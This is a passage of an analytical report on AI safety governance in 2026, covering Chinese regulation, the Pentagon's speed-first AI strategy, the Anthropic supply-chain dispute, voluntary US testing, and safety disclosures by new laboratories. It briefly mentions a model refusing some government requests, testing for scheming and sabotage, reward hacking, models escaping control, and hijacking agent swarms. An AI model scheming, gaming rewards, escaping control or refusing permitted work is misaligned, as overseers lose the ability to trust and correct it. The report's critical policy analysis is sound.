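The case that China does give weight to safety rests on its laws and official priorities. China had binding AI rules before its rivals did, and it delayed commercial launches while it finished them. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers for the December 2025 AI Safety Index praised safety practices that Chinese regulation requires, including content labels and incident reports. In July 2026 Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under human control". China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes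 and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Much of this evidence is compatible, because the two sides measure different things. China regulates everyday harm and banned content more heavily than the United States does. Its laws on catastrophic risk are weaker than California's, which require large developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's, which require tests of the most capable models. Chinese officials now describe loss of control over AI in more detail than many Western politicians do, but they haven't imposed a corresponding duty on developers.

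Part of the reason may be that officials often see the danger as coming from American AI. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten Chinese infrastructure. Officials who expect attacks from abroad will want better defences first, and may be slower to ask what DeepSeek's next model can do.

That could change once a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Tang Jie of Z.ai predicted one by the end of 2026. Sheehan thinks China is well prepared to respond, because it already has offices, filing procedures and tests that it could extend from political content to cyber attack. A ChinaTalk essay outlines three possible responses, in which Beijing lets the company release the model freely, limits it to ministries and trusted companies, or keeps it entirely out of public view.

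On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export-control list and required exporters to start registering them at once, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is unclear whether posting a model's weights online would count as an export. If it does, Beijing could stop developers from posting a dangerous model's weights online without passing a safety law. But officials might use the same power to protect a commercial advantage and leave the model untested.

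## United States military and federal AI programmes

The United States government buys from the large AI developers and loosely supervises them. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) buys their models for soldiers and analysts. Other parts of the government test some of those models and have asked the companies for promises about safety. A sentence in the military's January 2026 AI strategy is the clearest evidence that the government puts speed first.

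### What Hegseth ordered

The Department of War (2026) set out the strategy in a six-page memorandum that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. It was one of three memoranda that day on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth describes military AI as a race and orders the whole department to become "AI-first".

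The department has seven "pace-setting projects". In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is about deterrence. GenAI.mil offers leading AI models to the department's three million staff, and Enterprise Agents automates office work.

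| Deadline | Order |
|---|---|
| 8 February (30 days) | Every service, combatant command and agency names at least three more AI projects to speed up |
| 10 March (60 days) | Every part of the department submits a plan for hiring AI staff |
| 9 April (90 days) | The department's AI office sets tests of models' "objectivity" to guide purchases |
| 8 July (180 days) | Contracts for AI services include standard "any lawful use" wording |
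| 9 July (six months) | The seven projects give their first demonstrations |
| Continuing | New commercial models reach users within 30 days of public release |

None of these deadlines is for a safety test. Hegseth wants monthly figures on how fast the projects deploy AI, and funding that depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. He doesn't ask for a count of accidents or wrong answers. A system that often misidentified targets should eventually score badly on helping missions, but only after soldiers had used it.

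### "Imperfect alignment"

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells his officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If Hegseth means "alignment" as AI researchers use the word, he is telling the military to field models that may not do what their operators want, because he thinks waiting is riskier.

But officials also talk about alignment between offices, and he may only mean that nobody should wait for the whole Pentagon to agree. He uses forms of the word twice elsewhere in the memo, both times to mean consistency with a policy. The surrounding sentences are about how quickly the department learns and adopts technology, which fits either meaning. The AI meaning seems somewhat more likely, since whoever drafted an AI strategy probably knew how people in the field would read the word.

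The rest of the memo supports the same reading. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes testing and certification, which could mean obstacles to testing or the tests themselves. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

The 30-day target for deploying new models is sensible in purpose, because models improve quickly and a two-year approval process would leave soldiers with an obsolete model that might also be less reliable. But if testers found on day 25 that a new model often mistranslated intercepted messages, the military would have to miss the target or deploy the model anyway. Hegseth has made meeting the target a primary criterion for buying models.

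Hegseth also redefines "responsible AI". The Pentagon used to use the phrase for things like reliability and human responsibility. In his section on it, Hegseth bars models with "ideological" tuning that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose usage policies could limit lawful military applications. He doesn't mention error rates or loss of control in that section.

### What the money buys

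Hegseth gives no total for spending on AI. For 2026 the department asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Spending the full $800 million in one year would equal about 6% of the autonomy request.

These contracts still matter a lot for safety, because the military mostly relies on commercial companies to train its general-purpose models. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Hegseth saying that the department is "tapping into America's commercial genius". The Pentagon therefore inherits whatever safety work its suppliers did. In January, while xAI was struggling to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs, the department was planning to put Grok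 on classified and unclassified networks (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). Image filters matter little to an intelligence analyst, but xAI's lack of a named person who can stop a release matters more, unless the Pentagon does its own tests.

The government also funds its own research, including some on reliability. DARPA, the military's research agency, has a programme called AIQ that looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and can't do. Another, SABER, is building a team to attack battlefield AI and find its weaknesses. Both are real safety work, though the same department wants models in use within 30 days. They would do more for safety if a bad result from SABER could delay a deployment.

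The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is a civilian programme, although Hegseth plans to use its computing platform. Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train AI models for science and build AI agents that can test hypotheses. The Energy Department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In December 2025 it announced more than $320 million in early investments.

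The protections in Trump's order are mainly about security: classification, cyber security, supply chains and user vetting. They should make it harder for a spy to steal a model, but they don't require anyone to check whether a model trained on the laboratories' biology data could help a legitimate or careless user make something dangerous. The laboratories have people who could do such checks well. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, helped Anthropic build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons.

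### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms conflicted with "any lawful use" because they barred the military from using the company's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop these limits, and Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

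On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Anthropic sued to challenge the designation under one law in California and under the other in Washington, D.C.

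Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk by two votes to one.

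The two courts reached different results, but neither found that Anthropic had acted in bad faith. The law in the California case is mainly about adversaries who might sabotage a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate one, and the majority held that whether it applied depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malice too, and that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk it describes.

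Anthropic and the Pentagon both cite concerns about reliability. Anthropic argues that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon worries that Claude might refuse a lawful order when lives depend on it. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. There was also a disagreement over a sensitive military operation abroad.

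The Pentagon's evidence has weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

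The military has good reason not to let a supplier decide which lawful missions its software will support. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by ending the contract and buying from a competitor. It also barred contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, which showed other developers how much business they might lose over a safety restriction.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The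 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work at the end of February, within hours of Anthropic's break with the government. OpenAI said the contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes but prohibited mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard too.

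OpenAI's limits sound much like Anthropic's, but OpenAI said its limits reflected existing law and Pentagon policy. If a contract requires human control only where Pentagon policy requires it, the Pentagon can loosen the limit by changing the policy, without asking the supplier. Anthropic wanted limits that couldn't be changed without its agreement. OpenAI can argue that elected governments ought to make these decisions and that it keeps its own technical safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell how much protection those safeguards give on a classified network.

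### The rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. The directive doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them.

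The directive is more specific than most companies' safety frameworks, since it sets out who has to approve what, and when. Hegseth doesn't mention it in the January memo, so he presumably left it in force. But the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, and Hegseth wants officials to treat questions of risk "as if we were at war". The directive is also department policy rather than a statute, so its requirements appear to be among those the Barrier Removal Board can waive. A public list of the board's waivers would show whether it has waived them for any weapon.

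### Testing models before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order's aims as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation, protecting government and private computer systems, and preventing the theft of American technology. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

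The order led to a testing scheme, which officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that companies can submit an advanced model up to 30 days before release and that the government promises to keep their information confidential. In November, TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) still described the scheme as voluntary, with intelligence agencies screening the models.

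The government has some advantages over other testers, including classified knowledge of what a weapon-maker or hostile hacker would need. It also has thirty days to test a model, far longer than the five that some outside testers now get. But the threshold for testing is classified, so the public can't tell which models a company should have submitted. A company can apparently release its model even after a worrying result. The scheme might prevent a disaster if officials privately persuade a company to wait, but nobody outside would learn of it.

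### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, choosing voluntary promises over regulation. Anthropic had lost in the appeals court four days earlier. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them.

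According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities through strong internal controls, set up internal teams to do so, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump calls the accord morally binding.

At first these promises had no dates. On 3 December officials met the six companies and announced some, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

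| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for making sure models do not access systems "in unexpected ways" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord noticeably better, because journalists can ask on 1 January whether xAI's owner, SpaceX, has hired an auditor. It badly needs one, given what the AI Safety Index found. But each company seems free to choose its own auditor and set its own minimum standards. If an auditor reports privately to the company that pays it, the public will know only that an audit took place. The promises also cover how companies run their models, not what the Pentagon does with models it has bought.

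### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use his term where the law allows. The Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October, is therefore a task force on AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

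The task force's charter calls for plans to deal with AI threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", as The Standard's *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'* reported. Officials expect industry to take the lead in managing the risks. Hegseth is a member, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon research chief who receives the monthly reports on AI speed, is a vice chair, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Both know how the military uses AI, but they would have to criticise their own programme if it turned out to be one of the risks.

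The Force first met on 15 October. It agreed to work on cyber security, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and to develop a way for AI developers to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It also commissioned a report on these risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

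The venture capitalist David Sacks co-chairs that council. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that a month earlier he had said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". His view deserves the same caution as the Future of Life Institute's. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported that the council plans to consult experts including Nobel laureates, and they may disagree with him. Readers can judge the council's report partly by whether it describes the summer's incidents in detail and identifies what would have prevented them.

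The council had apparently not published its report by early December. The Force must also report within 120 days, which would mean by 1 February 2027 if that period began with Trump's announcement. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force to work with the Force. The task force's duties include prosecuting misuse of AI and advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

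### Talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in September and agreed that safety measures were necessary. Axios reported that the United States then announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation from Washington through an incident channel could prevent retaliation. The channel would reduce the damage from an accident, but it wouldn't make either military test its systems more carefully.

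### Reading a military order

Hegseth's memo is unusually good evidence of his priorities because he was giving orders to subordinates, who need to know which goal to sacrifice when two conflict. He told them to favour speed. A company writes its safety framework partly for customers, regulators and critics, so it has good reason to make safety sound important throughout. Someone at Meta must occasionally decide that a launch matters more than another month of tests, but nobody would expect Meta's framework to say so. Hegseth did publish his memo, however, and may have exaggerated to impress voters, investors or Beijing.

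The memo is much weaker evidence of what happens inside the programmes. Hegseth put some of them in a classified annex. A colonel who would take the blame if a drone swarm attacked American troops has a strong reason to test it thoroughly, whatever the secretary says about blockers. Another programme might ignore the weapons directive, and the public probably wouldn't find out. Some members of Congress and inspectors can see classified test results, but they usually can't publish them. The Chinese military is even more secretive, so comparing published documents can't establish which military is more careful.

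### Is delay a security risk?

Clayton gives the basic argument for speed: "The risk of not being first is high." If China fielded AI that found targets or software flaws faster than American systems, American troops might die because of a delay that officials had thought prudent. Waiting can also leave known weaknesses open for longer, especially in cyber defence. Some failures appear only when soldiers use a system in the field, so a department that experiments early may find them sooner than one that keeps testing in a laboratory.

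Critics reply that this reasoning can justify almost any risk. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that once the administration treats technological leadership as a matter of national security, it can call any slowdown dangerous. If each side speeds up because the other might, both could end up with less reliable weapons and no lasting advantage. Fielding a system first brings little benefit if it attacks the wrong targets, and commanders who have seen it fail may refuse to use the next one.

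If the best Chinese models are about six months behind, as the evaluation of Kimi K3 suggested, an extra month of testing would use up about a sixth of the American lead, or less if the military tested only its most dangerous uses of AI. A general pause of a year would use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers paused too.

The harm an error can do also varies widely. If a model that summarises supply reports makes a mistake, an officer can usually correct it the same afternoon, so 30 days may be plenty of time to test it. Hegseth applies the same 30-day target to new models in Agent Network, which is developing agents for work that ends in an attack.

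## Well-funded developers that the ratings leave out

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), an American laboratory with no product, has raised about $8 billion, more than twice as much as Mistral raised in its record round of September 2026. The AI Safety Index grades Mistral but not SSI. The nine companies it grades are not the nine richest developers and may not be the nine most careless, so a list of bad performers drawn from the Index leaves out any developer that was not chosen for grading.

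### Who the selection rules exclude

The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly for the models they had released, so a laboratory that has never released one can't qualify, however much money it has. Thinking Machines Lab, another rich newcomer, released its first model in July, too late for the April rankings the institute used. The institute presumably left out Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent because their own models ranked too low.

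The regional rule doesn't help the Gulf states, because Chinese developers already represent Asia. The institute says it plans to cover more regions and companies.

These rules make sense for seven reviewers with limited time, since a model that millions of people use can do harm today. But because of them, three Fs among nine companies is not a failure rate for the whole industry.

It is unclear how many companies the industry contains. Journalists and investors call the new research laboratories "neolabs". The Economist counted 29, founded over two years, with $23 billion between them (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119, with $94.3 billion invested since 2024 (*当估值变成招聘工具*, 2026). Both counts average about $790 million per laboratory, so they differ mostly in which companies they include. Leonis includes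 robotics and AI-for-science companies, some of which may never build a model that could help anyone make a weapon.

Laws can miss the same developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a laboratory with billions of dollars but no customers is exempt from that requirement. Europe's heavier duties depend mainly on whether the computing used to train a model exceeds a threshold. Flapping Airplanes, which raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $6 billion, wants to train models with far less data and at lower cost, according to UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation*. If it succeeds, a dangerous model could fall well below the European threshold, and the Commission would have to identify the danger some other way.

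### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He had been OpenAI's chief scientist and had headed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI later disbanded the team. SSI says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

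The company raised $1 billion within four months and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia then invested about $5 billion, according to The Economist. NVIDIA (2026) did not give a sum when it announced the deal, but said its new chips would increase SSI's computing power tenfold.

SSI has made almost nothing public despite this funding. In July 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it had released no notable models or research papers. A month later 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) that the company had published no research in two years, and that its website had long held only a short mission statement and a link for job applicants. In August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that SSI had more than 50 employees and would launch its first model within days, but no news of a launch followed.

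Sutskever's history is some evidence that he is sincere. He worked on this problem at OpenAI before it was his company's selling point, and he has so far gone without the revenue an ordinary chatbot would bring. But a sincere founder can still run a laboratory with poor precautions. Elon Musk also presented xAI as a safer rival, and xAI now has an F. Pressure on SSI may also be growing, since Globes reports that its investors are thought to be pushing for progress towards a product.

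SSI has a reasonable excuse for not publishing its research. According to 机器之心, it develops capabilities and safety along a single technical path, so publishing how it makes a model safe might also show competitors how it makes one capable. But SSI could still publish a safety framework without giving away any science. The framework could set out who has the authority to stop a training run, what test result would make them do it, and how the company would respond if someone stole its weights.

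Nvidia says it invested in SSI after getting "rare access into the company's closely guarded research", and it describes SSI's aim as AI that is powerful and "robustly aligned". Its account is weak evidence about safety, because Nvidia also supplies SSI's chips, and Globes expects it to earn the money back through chip sales. Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention any safety tests or any conditions on the investment.

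Globes reports speculation that SSI's model can change its own weights while it reads, whereas existing models stop learning when their training ends. If this is true, tests before release would be less reassuring, because a customer's copy could be quite different a month later. A public plan would be more important, since SSI would need some way of checking models that had already passed.

### Thinking Machines

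Thinking Machines is also missing from the Index, but it has published far more. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, runs the company, which says it wants AI that extends human will and judgement. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had a product.

In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the company's next funding round at $1 billion or more. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, relayed a later figure of $5–6 billion. By November, the company was close to raising $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

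Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, along with its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). It had given four outside organisations early access, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI tested how Inkling treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. This is much more outside testing than xAI described for Grok 4.1.

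The testers' conclusion is less impressive than their list of tests. They found no abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models or, where the tests concerned safeguards, no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. That is a low standard, because testers have easily got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models. If every open developer compares its model with the last one released, the danger can also rise a little with each release, and nobody is responsible for the total increase.

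Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of Inkling's training. A model can learn undesirable behaviour from another model's answers, so it would help to know what the company filtered out. The model card may not give enough detail to tell. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and found almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document on training data.

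Anyone who downloads Inkling must also accept Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which may deter a company with lawyers but probably not someone planning an attack. The lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits to study the safety of open models, including how to help defenders more than attackers. Axios says more powerful successors to Inkling are already in training, and the tests that were adequate for Inkling may not be for them.

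### Other new laboratories

Reflection AI had raised $130 million when The Decoder wrote about it in early 2025. That October it announced a $2 billion round to build leading open-weight models in the United States. Its safety work should get the same scrutiny as Meta's and Mistral's, because it won't be able to withdraw a model after releasing the weights either.

AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. According to Ámbito's *Neolabs*, it aims to build AI that understands the physical world instead of mainly predicting text. IT桔子 (2026), which tracks Chinese start-ups, noted that the company planned to do only research in its first year. LeCun used to cite AI's lack of certain abilities as a reason not to worry. AMI Labs is trying to build some of those abilities, so its success would weaken his argument.

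David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Press reports in early 2026 put its first funding round at about $1 billion. The company wants AI to learn mainly by trial and error rather than from human writing. The Alibaba researchers' warning about reward hacking applies strongly to this kind of training, so testing Ineffable's systems for reward hacking would be especially informative.

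More such companies keep appearing. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which has 43 staff. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. That purpose is to speed up science, and the directors could fulfil it without testing a model for dangerous biological capabilities.

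### Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, according to METR's running list. Mistral and Z.ai, which the Index grades, had promised to do so but hadn't. All three frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction and cyber attack. Amazon adds AI that can automate AI research, Microsoft adds AI that can act with a high degree of autonomy, and Nvidia adds manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

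In 2025 Amazon also reported testing its Nova Premier model against all three thresholds in its framework, using methods that included attacks by experts and studies of how much the model helped people. It concluded that the model was safe to release. A report like this gives readers specific findings to challenge, which a framework alone does not. The Nova Premier report gives little information about the models Amazon has built since.

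These policies cover only part of what Amazon and Microsoft do in AI. Both companies sell other developers' models through their cloud services, and Amazon's framework applies to models that Amazon develops. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon depends mostly on Anthropic's safety work. This is a fair reason to leave Amazon out of a ranking of developers, but the company still matters to safety because a cloud provider can cut off a customer who misuses a model.

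Nvidia releases open models, one of which came last on Gray Swan's prompt-injection test. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch, in remarks relayed by iAfrica, that companies hosting an open model themselves want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in". Nvidia also supplies most of the industry's chips and funds some of its customers. It has invested in SSI and reportedly in Flapping Airplanes, and IT桔子 counted it among the backers of four of the nine AI companies that reached billion-dollar valuations within six months of their founding. If Nvidia asked companies for a safety framework before investing, it could probably get more of them written than the Index can.

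### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Neither Gulf state publishes a budget that shows what it spends on developing AI models, and many of the announced sums are for data centres or shares in foreign companies, so chips are an easier measure. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 3,800 Nvidia chips. Abu Dhabi is also planning a five-gigawatt AI campus, with five times the capacity Mistral hopes to have by 2030.

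Both countries build models as well as host them. G42 has released the Arabic-language Jais models, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the open-weight Falcon family. Humain offers ALLaM, another Arabic model. None of these has been a serious rival to the best American or Chinese models, though the new chips could change that.

Both Abu Dhabi developers signed the Seoul commitments, but by the end of 2025 only G42 had published a framework, which covers biological threats and cyber attack. A single grade for "the Emirates" would hide this difference. No Saudi organisation signed, so Humain, like DeepSeek, cannot be faulted for breaking the commitments.

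Much of the Gulf's computing power will serve foreign developers. OpenAI is the main customer for the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, and Humain agreed in 2025 to build a large data centre for xAI. The Gulf states' most important safety task may therefore be protecting other companies' model weights from theft. The American export approvals came with security and reporting requirements that may be stricter than anything in a voluntary framework. However, the public can't easily check whether the Gulf companies comply.

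### What these developers have published

The table is current as of December 2026. "Not searched" means that nobody looked for the document when compiling the table, so it is not evidence that the document doesn't exist. The SSI entry is based on general searches about the company, which could have missed an obscure page.

| Developer | Backing | Safety framework | Safety results for a named model |
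|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion raised | None found, December 2026 | No released model |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion raised, $5 billion more in negotiation | Approach to open weights and a use policy | Inkling, July 2026 |
| Reflection AI | $2 billion round in 2025 | Not searched | Not searched |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion raised | Not searched | Not searched |
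| Ineffable Intelligence | About $1 billion reported | Not searched | Not searched |
| Amazon | Its own revenue | Published by end of 2025 | Nova Premier, 2025; later models not searched |
| Microsoft | Its own revenue | Published by end of 2025 | Not searched |
| Nvidia | Its own revenue | Published by end of 2025 | Not searched |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi state funds and private investors | Published by end of 2025 | Not searched |
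| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government | None by end of 2025; later not searched | Not searched |
| Humain | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Not searched | Not searched |

### What silence means before a release

"None found" is weaker evidence against SSI than against Mistral, because even a careful laboratory has less to publish before its first release. It has no finished model to describe in a system card and no customers asking for one.

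An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that among those with a model on the market, 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones publish a framework. Finding no framework would then raise the chance that a developer is careless from 50% to 80%. If only 15% of careful developers and 5% of careless ones publish a framework before their first release, finding none at that stage would raise the chance to just 53%.

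The real percentages are unknown and may be less favourable to SSI than these. Magic, an American developer of coding models, has a small fraction of SSI's money but is one of the twelve companies on METR's list with a framework. SSI also has more reason than most laboratories to explain what it means by safety, because it put safety in its name.

An unreleased model can still be dangerous. Someone could steal its weights, or it could escape its developers' control while they use it for research. This risk should be small while a laboratory's models are weak, but it grows with computing power. SSI's silence will therefore matter more once the company has ten times as much computing power.

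Investors don't seem to be assessing these developers' safety either. Leonis compares the new laboratories to biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before they have anything to sell. But a drug company has to pass a series of clinical trials, the first of which is largely about safety, and both its investors and a regulator can see the results. The new laboratories have no such stages. IT桔子 found that investors in the nine fast-rising companies had little to judge them by except the founders' careers, and a good career in AI research doesn't show that someone will delay a launch for safety reasons.

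SSI's first release will be a much better test of how seriously it takes safety than anything available now, because the company will have a model to report on and outsiders will be able to probe that model for weaknesses. If SSI launches without describing its tests or saying who approved the release, it will have little excuse for its silence.

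## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under the same tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in the AI Safety Index, but they may still not be careful enough. That depends on how much harm their models could cause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. It is fair to ask whether Anthropic behaves as if he is right, though people who find his worry far-fetched may think the three companies already do plenty.

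### The critics' case

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ overall or a D+ on existential safety. They found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and said these three scored higher than the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

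Those grades depend partly on how dangerous the reviewers think AI is, but some of their complaints don't. No company ran trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, though Anthropic had run them for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reviewers found no independent audit at Anthropic and no formal audit at Google DeepMind. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only "after some period of broad internal use" of the model. Only OpenAI disclosed this timing, and the others may have done no better.

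Testing models before internal use matters more than it used to, because in the worst incidents of 2026 models caused trouble while their developers were training or testing them. A check just before public release would have come too late.

### How the pause commitments changed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Index's reviewers describe what is left as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what competitors do.

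This condition could make a pause very unlikely. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If a few months doesn't count as a significant lead, Anthropic will almost never have a significant lead.

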